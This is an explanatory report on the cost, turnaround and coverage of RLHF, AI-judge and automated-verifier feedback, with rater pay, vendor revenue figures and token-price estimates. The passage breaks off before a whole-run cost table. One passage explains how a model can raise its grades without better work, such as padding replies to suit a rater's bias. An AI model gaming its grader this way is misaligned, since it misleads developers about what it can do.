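# Cost, speed and coverage of human, AI and automated training feedback

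## What is training feedback, and where does it come from?

Training feedback consists of the judgements that developers use to change how a language model behaves after it has learned to produce text. The model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. It can then continue a passage, but it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how one such model completes an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model fills in the name and then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia.

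Developers next give the model examples of good answers to imitate. The model then writes its own answers, and a grader outside the model marks them. The grader may be a physician, a contractor comparing chatbot replies, a second language model, or a short program that checks an answer against a key. These graders differ greatly in price, speed and the work they can mark. They also differ in how easily a model can get good marks it hasn't earned, so a developer who chooses a grader on price may also affect what the model learns to do.

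### One prompt, from answer to update

Lambert uses the prompt "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics" as an example of a question with no single right answer. Suppose a model writes two replies to it, which differ because the model's word choice is partly random. Reply A defines the term and illustrates it with an hour spent studying instead of earning wages. Reply B is longer and confuses opportunity cost with money spent. A human rater reads both and picks A. That choice is a label, which is one recorded judgement of a model's output.

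As Lambert points out, the label only means that the rater preferred one reply to the other, and both may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one reply, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the rating to A or B before using it.

One label covers one pair of replies, and training needs a verdict on a huge number of replies that no rater will ever see. So the developer collects many thousands of labels and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what the raters would have chosen. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. If it gives reply A the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, then

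probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives the highest probability it can to the choices raters made. Only the gap between two scores is meaningful, so a score of 4 is neither good nor bad on its own.

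The developer then gives the original model a new prompt, and the reward model scores its reply. This score is the reward, which the training step uses to make replies that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. The algorithm usually also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version that entered this stage, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and will give some bad replies high scores. This cycle often repeats for thousands of batches.

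This process is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the version that later work treats as standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to rank replies from OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Lambert, the contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yields six to 36 pairwise labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says ChatGPT's training follows the same outline, in which the model replies to a prompt, the replies are rated, and the ratings are used to update the model. The ratings combine several reward signals, each with its own weight.

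### Two shortcuts

The simplest way to take people out of this loop is to have a language model supply the labels and keep everything else the same. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a term from the AI company Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) prompted an existing model to compare two replies and recorded the probability it gave to each, say 60% and 40%. They asked about every pair twice, once in each order, because such models tend to favour a reply based on its position. They then trained a reward model on the averaged results, as they would on human choices.

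A language model in this role is called an AI judge, and it can also provide the reward directly, without a reward model. In the direct version that Lee and colleagues introduced, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 during training. The system averages the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. For example, if the judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the average is 7.5. The reward is this average rescaled to a range from −1 to 1.

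Lee and colleagues also cut out the reward model because reward models go stale. A reward model that learned from the replies of an early version of the model being trained gets worse at scoring as training makes new replies less like those early ones. The developer can collect new labels and train a new reward model, but that takes time. An off-the-shelf judge doesn't go stale in this way because it didn't learn from those early replies.

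Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for one task or field. Lambert reprints one for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include whether the reply names exactly five artefacts and whether each comes from a different culture and period. The judge checks the criteria one by one, and the system combines the results into a single reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most developers of such systems use one judge model and give the choice little thought. Its own method uses several judges, and it uses the spread between their scores as well as the scores themselves. Each extra judge requires another model call for every reply.

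The other shortcut needs prompts whose answers a program can check. If the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the reply and compare it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Such a program is called an automated verifier. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs with known results. In another of Lambert's examples, a function for Fibonacci numbers has to return 55 for the tenth. Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Researchers call training with automated verifiers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

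A checker of this sort tests only what its rule covers. The program that compares an answer with 77 gives the same reward for sound arithmetic and for a lucky guess. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check correctness does not settle what to reward, because a developer may also care about style, consistency or length and has to decide how much each should count.

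### Who or what does the judging

Specialists are people trained in the task's field, such as a physician who reads a model's treatment advice or a programmer who reviews its code. They can label replies themselves, or write the rubric and leave the marking to an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work that used expert rubrics to grade open-ended writing, attempts to replicate research, and professional reasoning where mistakes are serious.

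Crowd raters need no credential in the subject. They follow written instructions and work either directly for the developer or through a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters. Crowd raters are not always clearly distinct from specialists, because developers select crowd raters too. For example, Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly on the results of a screening test.

AI judges and automated verifiers are the two non-human sources of feedback, and both can either provide labels for a reward model or score replies directly. Verifiers normally score replies directly, but a developer can also create a label by pairing a reply that passed with one that failed.

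The fifth source is the product's users. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, and some occasionally show two replies for the user to choose between. Developers can use the results just to compare versions of a model, or they can also train on them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. These ratings cost almost nothing because users give them in passing, without pay. But the developer has little control over who rates, which replies get rated, and what a thumbs-up means.

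### Paying for labels and paying for rewards

Developers buy a human label once and can reuse it through the reward model for as long as that model stays accurate. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank replies to about 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on those rankings. They then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

A system that uses a direct judge or a verifier must call it again for every output, which can require a great many calls. Lambert describes training with verifiers as hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, usually with several replies per problem on each pass.

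One formula covers all of these cases:

**cost per usable judgement = fixed cost / number of uses + running cost / share of judgements kept**

The fixed cost is what the developer spends before the first judgement: instructions and training for raters, a rubric, a test suite, or an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader where a model trains by trial and error. The number of uses is the number of usable judgements that this spending supports. The running cost is the price of one more judgement, in rater time or computing. The last term accounts for the judgements that developers throw away. Lambert writes that when a vendor supplies human labels, the early batches serve partly to work out what the buyer wants, and the buyer should expect to discard more of them than of the later ones.

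An example with invented figures, in arbitrary units, shows how set-up costs and discarded labels raise the cost of each usable label. If a developer spends 1,000 units on instructions and training, buys 10,000 human labels at 1 unit each, and discards a fifth of them, each of the 8,000 usable labels costs 1,000/8,000 + 1/0.8, or 1.375 units. If an AI judge costs 0.02 units a call, with no set-up cost and no discarded labels, each of its labels costs about 1/69 as much.

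The comparison changes when the developer counts the cost per reward instead of per label. The 11,000 units spent on human labels become the fixed cost of a reward model, leaving out the computing needed to train it. If the reward model scores a million outputs at 0.001 units each, a reward costs 0.012 units in total. The judge, scoring outputs directly, still costs 0.02 units per output, so the human labels are now cheaper. But if the reward model goes out of date and the developer has to buy four rounds of labels over the same million outputs, a reward costs 0.045 units and the judge is cheaper again. People usually compare these sources by price per label, but which is cheaper also depends on how many rewards each label supports before it goes out of date.

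The formula also shows why specialist rubrics are appealing. A specialist who writes a rubric adds to the fixed cost once, and an AI judge can then apply the rubric many times, whereas having the specialist label replies adds to the running cost with every reply. Most of the cost of a test suite also comes before its first use, so a suite is expensive if a developer uses it once but may cost next to nothing per reply if it checks ten thousand replies.

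### Turnaround, coverage and influence

Cost per judgement leaves out three properties that decide whether a judgement is worth having.

Turnaround is the time between a model producing an output and a judgement of that output being ready to use in training. A long turnaround delays training and can also make the labels out of date, because the model may have changed by the time they arrive. A reward model scores a reply almost at once, but the human judgements it was trained on may be months old.

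Coverage is the range of tasks that a feedback source can judge meaningfully. A spelling checker will catch a misspelt word in a wedding speech but cannot tell whether the speech is funny. Similarly, automated verifiers work only where a developer can state in advance what a right answer looks like, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* stresses. Some limits on coverage are harder to see. A crowd rater will label a proof in advanced mathematics if the instructions ask for it, but the label doesn't show whether the rater could follow the proof.

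A source of feedback is open to influence if the model under evaluation can raise its grades without doing better work. A waiter who brings a free dessert with the feedback card will probably get a higher mark for the same dinner. Influence differs from the random mistakes of a tired rater, which tend to average out over thousands of labels and give the model no pattern to learn. If a rater reliably prefers longer replies, the model will learn to write at length whether or not the extra words help, because training makes whatever earns reward more likely. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the grader's bias is consistent and training runs long enough for the model to pick it up.

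## What does a human judgement cost?

Most of what a developer pays for a human judgement is the cost of somebody's time. Raters usually work by the hour, so the price depends on how many judgements they get through in one. Developers often put the same item to several raters, because one person's opinion of a chatbot reply is not very reliable, and they discard some of the results. If a vendor supplies the raters, it adds its own charge. Together this gives:

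**cost per usable item = (hourly pay × minutes per judgement / 60) × raters per item / (share kept × raters' share of the bill)**

An item is whatever the raters judge, such as one reply or a pair of replies. If raters receive two thirds of what the customer pays, every dollar of pay costs the customer $1.50. A developer that hires raters directly can set the last term to 1, but must then handle recruiting, checking and payroll itself.

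### Crowd work at 17 cents a judgement

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes an academic experiment in enough detail to fill in most of the formula. The experiment tested whether it matters if people score replies one at a time or compare them in pairs. Thirteen raters hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, scored single replies from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared pairs and could call the two replies equal. The raters earned $18 an hour, and their 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons cost about $1,000 in total, or about 17 cents a judgement.

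At 30 cents a minute, 17 cents pays for about 33 seconds. The replies averaged around 50 words, so a rater could read two of them in that time but could hardly look anything up. If the $1,000 includes a commission to Amazon, the raters had even less time.

Each item went to four workers, which brings the price to 67 cents an item. For the comparisons, Bansal and colleagues took the majority view of three workers as the right answer and checked how often the fourth worker gave it. The agreement score was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side had answered "equal". Buying one judgement per pair would cost a quarter as much, but the majority of three other workers would often disagree with it, so a developer might pay for all four.

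Ties also raise the cost of each usable pair. A reward model trained on pairs learns nothing from two replies of equal merit, so the team's method drops tied pairs before training. If a fifth of the pairs were ties (a hypothetical share), a usable pair would cost 83 cents instead of 67 cents.

Paying for ratings can also produce different preferences from paying for comparisons. When the team turned the ratings into comparisons by giving the win to the reply with the higher score, the result differed from the raters' direct comparisons on 58% of the pairs. Some of those mismatches are a tie on one side and a preference on the other, but the agreement is still poor for two data sets that are both supposed to record which reply people like.

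Bansal and colleagues trained on labels from a language model rather than on these human labels, because they thought collecting enough human labels would be too expensive. The language model's labels were much cheaper. At the rates they paid for human labels, four judgements on each of 100,000 pairs would cost about $67,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a large AI company.

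A developer can also get more labels from each reading by asking raters to rank several replies at once. If a contractor paid $18 an hour took ten minutes to rank nine replies, the most that Ouyang and colleagues asked for, each of the 36 resulting pairs would cost about 8 cents. These 36 labels would carry less information than 36 separate comparisons, because many of them follow from the others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, for example, then A also ranks above C.

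### Specialist work at $63 a judgement

Suppose a physician replaces the crowd rater, earns $125 an hour and needs 20 minutes to read a case and judge a model's answer. The pay is about $42. If the vendor pays contractors two thirds of what it charges, the customer pays about $63. Having a second physician judge the same answer raises the customer's cost to $125. If the developer then discards one item in five, each usable item costs about $156.

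The hourly rate in this example comes from Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to write and grade training data for AI developers. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and it greatly affects the cost. The physician's $42 is 250 times the crowd worker's 17 cents, because the physician earns seven times as much per hour and spends 36 times as long. A physician who could judge the answer in two minutes would cost the customer about $6, and one who took an hour would cost $188.

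Some of the work takes much longer than an hour. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes a writer called Katya (a pseudonym) who lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT and then joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal reply to each, and then wrote detailed criteria for what made a reply ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

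Katya first came to Mercor through a job advert offering at least $45 an hour. If a task like hers took three hours to write and one hour to review, all at $45 an hour, the pay would be $180 and the bill would be $270.

Specialist projects also split the work in other ways. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who works for Mercor in the evenings. She is one of 40 people who write tasks about fictional cases, such as drafting the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. When three teams work on one example, the developer pays for all their hours.

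$270 may be a reasonable price for a specialist's rubric because the rubric can be reused. If an AI judge applies it to 1,000 replies, the specialist's work adds 27 cents per reply to the cost of running the judge. The same price would be far too high for a single label, since $270 buys about 1,600 crowd judgements.

This is roughly the trade that AI companies have been making. According to 凤凰网, chatbots that learned from raters' scores got good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception because automated verifiers could check the code. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such check, so the companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work in their field looks like.

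### Advertised pay and what workers receive

Pay figures come mainly from vendors, which have a reason to quote high numbers because they need applicants. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's advertised rates and its summary of salary data from Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* gives rates from several vendors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats others from Bloomberg, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives a few more from Mercor.

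| Work or field | Hourly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's summary of salary sites, in Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Same summary |
| General tasks, such as reviewing search results | about $50 | Reported pay, in Al Bayan |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | Advert, in PYMNTS |
| Poets | up to $150 | Mercor, in Mint |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor advert, in Dagens PS |
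| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advert, in PYMNTS |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 | Mercor advert, in Dagens PS |
| Chemists with advanced degrees | up to $200 | Alignerr, part of the vendor Labelbox, in Al Bayan |
| Physicians | $110–250 | Mercor advert, in Dagens PS |
| Psychiatrists | up to $350 | Mercor advert, in Al Bayan |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | Advert, in PYMNTS |
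| Consultants and investment bankers | $300–500 | Surge AI advert, in Al Bayan |
| Venture capital partners | up to $1,000 | Surge AI advert, in Al Bayan |

Many of these are ceilings. An advert for "up to $1,000" doesn't reveal how many people earn that, or whether anyone does.

Averages are more useful for estimating cost, but Mercor has given several. Its website lists an average of more than $95 an hour. Al Bayan reports that the company gave a figure of about $105. Dagens PS cites $111 from Mercor's page for experts and about $125 from an interview that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave to Fast Company. The differences may come from different dates or groups of workers. The physician example uses $125, the highest of the four. At $95, the first judgement in that example would cost the customer about $48 instead of $63.

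Mercor's total pay provides a rough check on these averages. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, or $930 a week. At $111 an hour, the average contractor would work a little over eight hours a week, which is plausible because many have other jobs. El Cronista mentions a hospital doctor who does about ten hours a week on top of her shifts. But if contractors averaged 20 hours a week, the same total would come to about $47 an hour, and all of Mercor's averages would be far too high.

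Some workers report pay that matches the adverts. An Italian lawyer told Fast Company that his assignments start at around $80 an hour, within the advertised range, and a physician said that Mercor's hourly rate matches his pay as a doctor, as Dagens PS relays. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of AI training as from 40 hours of social work. Katie Williams, a video editor in Houston, took a Mercor job paying up to $45 an hour and spent about six months captioning clips and rating generated videos, according to Mint. Pay varies widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

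Other workers report earning much less than the adverts promise. Dagens PS reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company offering €26 an hour or more for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as about €3. The article also mentions complaints about unpaid tests and interviews that led to no work. One worker said a company closed their account over a cheating accusation, which the worker denies, and left $3,000 of work unpaid. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

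Unpaid hours reduce a worker's hourly earnings without reducing what the developer pays. Someone who does ten paid hours at $45 after five unpaid hours of tests and onboarding earns $30 an hour, but the developer is still billed for ten hours at the full rate. The advertised rate can therefore be roughly right for estimating what a label costs even when it overstates what the worker earns.

### The reported shortage of specialists

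Foody says AI developers want three to four times as many specialists as Mercor can supply. He sells access to specialists, so he benefits if customers believe they are scarce. Still, companies are acting as if good people are hard to find. LinkedIn has been testing its own marketplace for AI training work at up to $150 an hour, according to Dagens PS, and Mercor pays a $250 bonus to people who refer new contractors.

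A general shortage of workers is harder to reconcile with who does the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who need extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who are struggling to find work. Mercor has more than 100,000 people in its network, by Foody's count, but only about 30,000 work in a given week. Some of the others may not want more hours, but Katya did, and she was willing to start a new project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract.

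The most likely explanation is that developers are short of people in a few specialities at a time, and those specialities keep changing. Al Bayan reports that projects in a field shrink once the model has learned enough of the skill. Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor, said the model learned so quickly from her corrections that within a few weeks it relied on her less.

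Better models also make useful examples harder to produce. Mercor's specialists often have to invent a problem the model gets wrong and then correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who does similar work for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he gave the latest version of ChatGPT problems he was sure no model would solve within two years, and had an answer in half an hour.

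Human feedback in a field can become much more expensive as models improve, even if the advertised pay stays flat. Suppose a mathematician on $125 an hour spends two hours on each problem, and the model solves three out of every four. Only the one it fails to solve is useful for this purpose, so each usable problem takes eight hours, which is $1,000 in pay and $1,500 on the bill. If the model improves and solves nine out of ten, the bill rises to $3,750 per usable problem.

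### What the vendors keep

The most detailed account of a vendor's finances comes from leaked documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That puts the 2025 total at about $360 million. Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to contractors.

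Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same report (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). The summary puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, at about 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The investment research firm Sacra puts contractors' share at 60–70%.

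If contractor pay is the only direct cost, a specialist paid $125 an hour costs the customer $171 an hour at a 27% margin and $187 at 33%. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030, which would raise the price to $231 and then $284 if pay stayed the same.

The forecasts deserve less weight than the past figures because Mercor was trying to raise $500 million at the time, at a valuation of about $20 billion, and forecasts of higher margins help attract investors. Margins could also rise without Mercor charging more for people's time. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs RL environments, and it may be able to sell one environment to several customers.

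The daily payments of more than $4 million fit the leaked figures fairly well. If they are two thirds of the bill, customers pay about $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year. The leaked figures give an annual rate of $2 billion, based on June's revenue. All of these numbers come directly or indirectly from Mercor, so the match only shows that the company's figures are consistent with each other.

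About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information reports that Mercor told potential investors its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the newer developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Another such customer, Meta, suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Mercor predicts that foundation-model companies will bring in less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but it made that forecast for investors.

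Figures for its competitors are more limited. Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital, according to a Fast Company article relayed by Dagens PS. The revenue figures for Scale AI come from a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Where the figure comes from |
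|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | First half of 2026 | Leaked documents |
| Mercor | about $360 million, gross | 2025 | Worked out from the same documents |
| Surge AI | over $1 billion, not stated whether gross | Not stated | Press report |
| Scale AI | about $870 million, not stated whether gross | 2024 | Press report |
| Scale AI | $2 billion | 2025 | The company's own forecast, in the press |

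There are no published margins for Surge AI or Scale AI, so the two-thirds share describes only Mercor and may not hold for the rest of the industry.

Estimates of what buyers spend are similar in size. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a TIME magazine estimate that each major developer spends about $1 billion a year on human data. Lu writes for a company that sells recruiting software, and its readers are people who might recruit for AI developers. But Scale AI's forecast, Surge AI's $1 billion and Mercor's 2025 revenue add up to roughly $3.4 billion, about what three or four such developers would spend. The sum is crude because the Surge AI figure is undated and the vendors have other customers.

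### The end of Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Bansal and colleagues used, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, which had let customers send them labelling and review jobs.

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 for jobs that were easy for people and hard for computers, such as sorting images or transcribing audio. Most of these jobs paid a few cents. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, Amazon tried to reposition the service in 2018 as a source of labels for AI training. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, and announced the full closure about a month later.

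The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's only explanation for the closure was that it had made an "assessment". Krista Pawloski, who did this work for years and now organises other workers, said the site had long been in decline because Amazon put less into it while rivals appeared and workers left for them. Doubts about quality had also grown because many workers were using language models to do their tasks.

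There still seems to be a market for crowd labelling despite Mechanical Turk's closure. Some insurance and travel companies were still using the platform when Amazon announced the closing date, and they had 35 days to find a replacement. Mercor's summary of the market still includes simple tasks at $12–25 an hour, and the $18 that Bansal and colleagues paid in 2023 is near the middle of that range. PYMNTS notes that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so most participants aren't experts.

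AI developers have shifted most of their effort and money from crowd raters to experts. Early chatbot training relied on people who ranked thousands of replies and flagged the unsafe ones. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* describes how developers started hiring doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs at $50–100 an hour when they turned to advanced mathematics, science and other reasoning tasks. Crowd raters often can't judge such work, and once a model gets the easy comparisons right, a developer gains little from buying more of them, however cheap they are.

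### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang argue that people now cost more than computing in the training of leading models. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported computing costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs.

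The comparison understates computing relative to labelling. The computing total covers only the final training run of each model, and the authors acknowledge that it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Developers run many experiments before a final run, and some fail. The labelling total includes everything the vendors earned, from any customer, whether or not the data was used in a released model. If developers spent more than 3.1 times as much on all their training and experiments as on the final runs alone, computing was the larger expense.

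A bigger problem is Zhu and Kang's claim that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If that had been the whole industry's revenue, an 88-fold rise would mean that all the vendors together earned about $10 million in 2023. Including the other vendors' 2024 revenue raises the 2023 figure, but not by much.

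The authors attribute most of the increase to Mercor, which grew very quickly from a tiny base. But if one company's revenue grows from $1 million to $100 million while a competitor already earns hundreds of millions, the extra $99 million can't multiply the industry's total by 88. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates. It shows that Mercor grew fast, but it is a poor measure of how fast developers' spending grew.

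Zhu and Kang also estimate labelling costs for two models with published training details, assuming that each human label costs $100. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and about $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning. Labelling those examples would cost about $14 million, or 28 times the computing bill. SkyRL-SQL, which turns ordinary questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. Labelling its examples would cost $60,000, or 167 times the computing bill.

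These estimates depend on the $100 figure, which buys a little over half an hour of a specialist's time at $187.50 an hour. That is a fair price for some work and far too high for other work. The paper correctly points out that human data would still cost more than computing in both cases if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten.

Human judgement would cost as much as computing at about $3.60 an example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. The specialist judgement, at $63, is far above both. Four crowd judgements, at 67 cents in total, would cost slightly more than the computing for SkyRL-SQL but less than a fifth of the computing for MiniMax-M1.

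So the claim is sound for these two models if specialists had to produce each example from scratch, but it is unclear whether they did. MiniMax did not itemise its labelling costs, and Zhu and Kang allow that another model could have supplied some of the data. The estimate that Lu relays suggests a simpler test for the largest developers. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on human data spends more on people than on computing only if its annual computing for training and experiments costs less than that. Zhu and Kang counted final runs, which aren't enough to determine this total.

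## What does an AI model's judgement cost?

Developers pay for an AI judge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price, currently about five times as high, for the tokens it writes. So:

**cost per label = number of readings × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)**

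The number of readings is more than one if the developer asks about the same pair of replies several times.

### Six cents in 2023

Lee and colleagues published a cost estimate alongside their experiments with AI labels. In one task, the judge compared two summaries of a Reddit post. The instructions, post and summaries together averaged 830 tokens, and the judge wrote a 61-token explanation before choosing. At the time, GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written, so each comparison cost 2.9 cents. The team asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, so a label cost 5.7 cents, which they rounded to 6.

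The human price is based on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged $90 to $129 per thousand units of 50 words, or about 11 cents per unit at the midpoint. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would cost 67 cents, nearly 12 times as much as the AI label.

The team paid neither price, because its AI labels came from Google's PaLM 2, not GPT-4, and its human labels came from existing data sets. Still, the human price looks about right for crowd work. Bansal and colleagues paid raters $1,000 to read about 400,000 words of replies, or 12.5 cents per 50 words.

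Lee and colleagues say their estimate leaves out the costs of training the human raters and setting up the AI labelling, as well as the difference in price between specialists and crowd raters. They also priced only one human reading of each pair, but many developers buy several.

Lambert gives a much wider gap for 2026. He puts one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and one AI preference at less than a cent. He doesn't break these figures down, and his example model, GPT-4o, is old. The $1 figure is easy to reproduce, though. If a vendor passes two thirds of the bill on to workers, four crowd judgements that pay them 67 cents in total would cost $1.

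### The same label at today's prices

Whether an AI label still costs less than a cent depends on which model judges and how much it writes. According to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rates for Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies also sell much cheaper models.

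The table below recalculates the price of Lee and colleagues' label, with two readings of 830 tokens each. In the first case the judge writes 61 tokens per reading, as theirs did. In the second it also writes an assumed 2,000 tokens of reasoning per reading. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers pay the output price for that text, as Adi (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*.

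| Judge | Price per million tokens, read / written | Short explanation | With 2,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | 0.2 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.45 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 1.8 cents | 17.8 cents |

Lambert's figure of "less than a cent" holds for most judges that answer briefly. With Sol or Sonnet, a label costs more than a cent if the judge writes more than about 330 tokens per reading, which is a few paragraphs. With Opus, the threshold is 84 tokens. Luna and Haiku could write almost 10,000 tokens per reading and stay under a cent. With the two top models, the reading alone costs 1.3 cents.

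Developers may not be able to get a short answer from the top models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that developers can't turn off reasoning in Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the previous top model, lists five levels of reasoning effort and no "off" setting. So 1.8 cents is a minimum for these models, and 17.8 cents may be closer to what a developer would pay. The higher figure is about the price of one judgement from Bansal and colleagues' crowd raters, although they read much shorter texts.

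The 830-token count may also be too low. MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026) equates a million tokens to roughly 555,000 words for recent Claude models and 750,000 for earlier ones, so the same text takes about 35% more tokens with the recent models. If that increase applies to Lee and colleagues' prompt and explanation, the short label from Opus 5.5 costs 1.2 cents instead of 0.9.

Longer work costs more to judge. If a model spends an hour on a programming task and leaves a record of 150,000 tokens, one reading by Fable 5.2 costs $1.20 before the judge writes anything. Haiku 5.5 costs 7.5 cents, even though Anthropic charges five times the usual rate for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Paying a person to read the same record at Google's old rate of 11 cents for 50 words would cost about $180.

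Developers pay less for an AI model's judgements if they can wait for them. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that it can process in bulk when it chooses. OpenAI takes 30% off some requests for a two-hour wait and 40% off for an eight-hour wait. These discounts suit the labels used to train a reward model, because a developer collects them before training. They are less useful for a judge that scores replies during training, since the model being trained can't learn from a reply until the score arrives.

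### The bill for a whole training run

Fractions of a cent add up because reinforcement learning needs many scores. If a model writes 64 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, one pass over the prompts needs 640,000 scores. Lee and colleagues trained their summariser for eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts, which comes to nearly a million scores if the model wrote one summary per post in each pass.

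A direct judge scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't need a second reading with the answers swapped. Each reading is assumed to use as many tokens as in the label above. The table compares the direct judge with a reward model trained on 92,000 labels, the number in the human data set that Lee and colleagues used for summaries. The reward model's running cost is based on 830 tokens per answer at Luna's input price, which stands in for the cost of running a small model on the developer's own computers. The comparison leaves out the computing needed to train the reward model.

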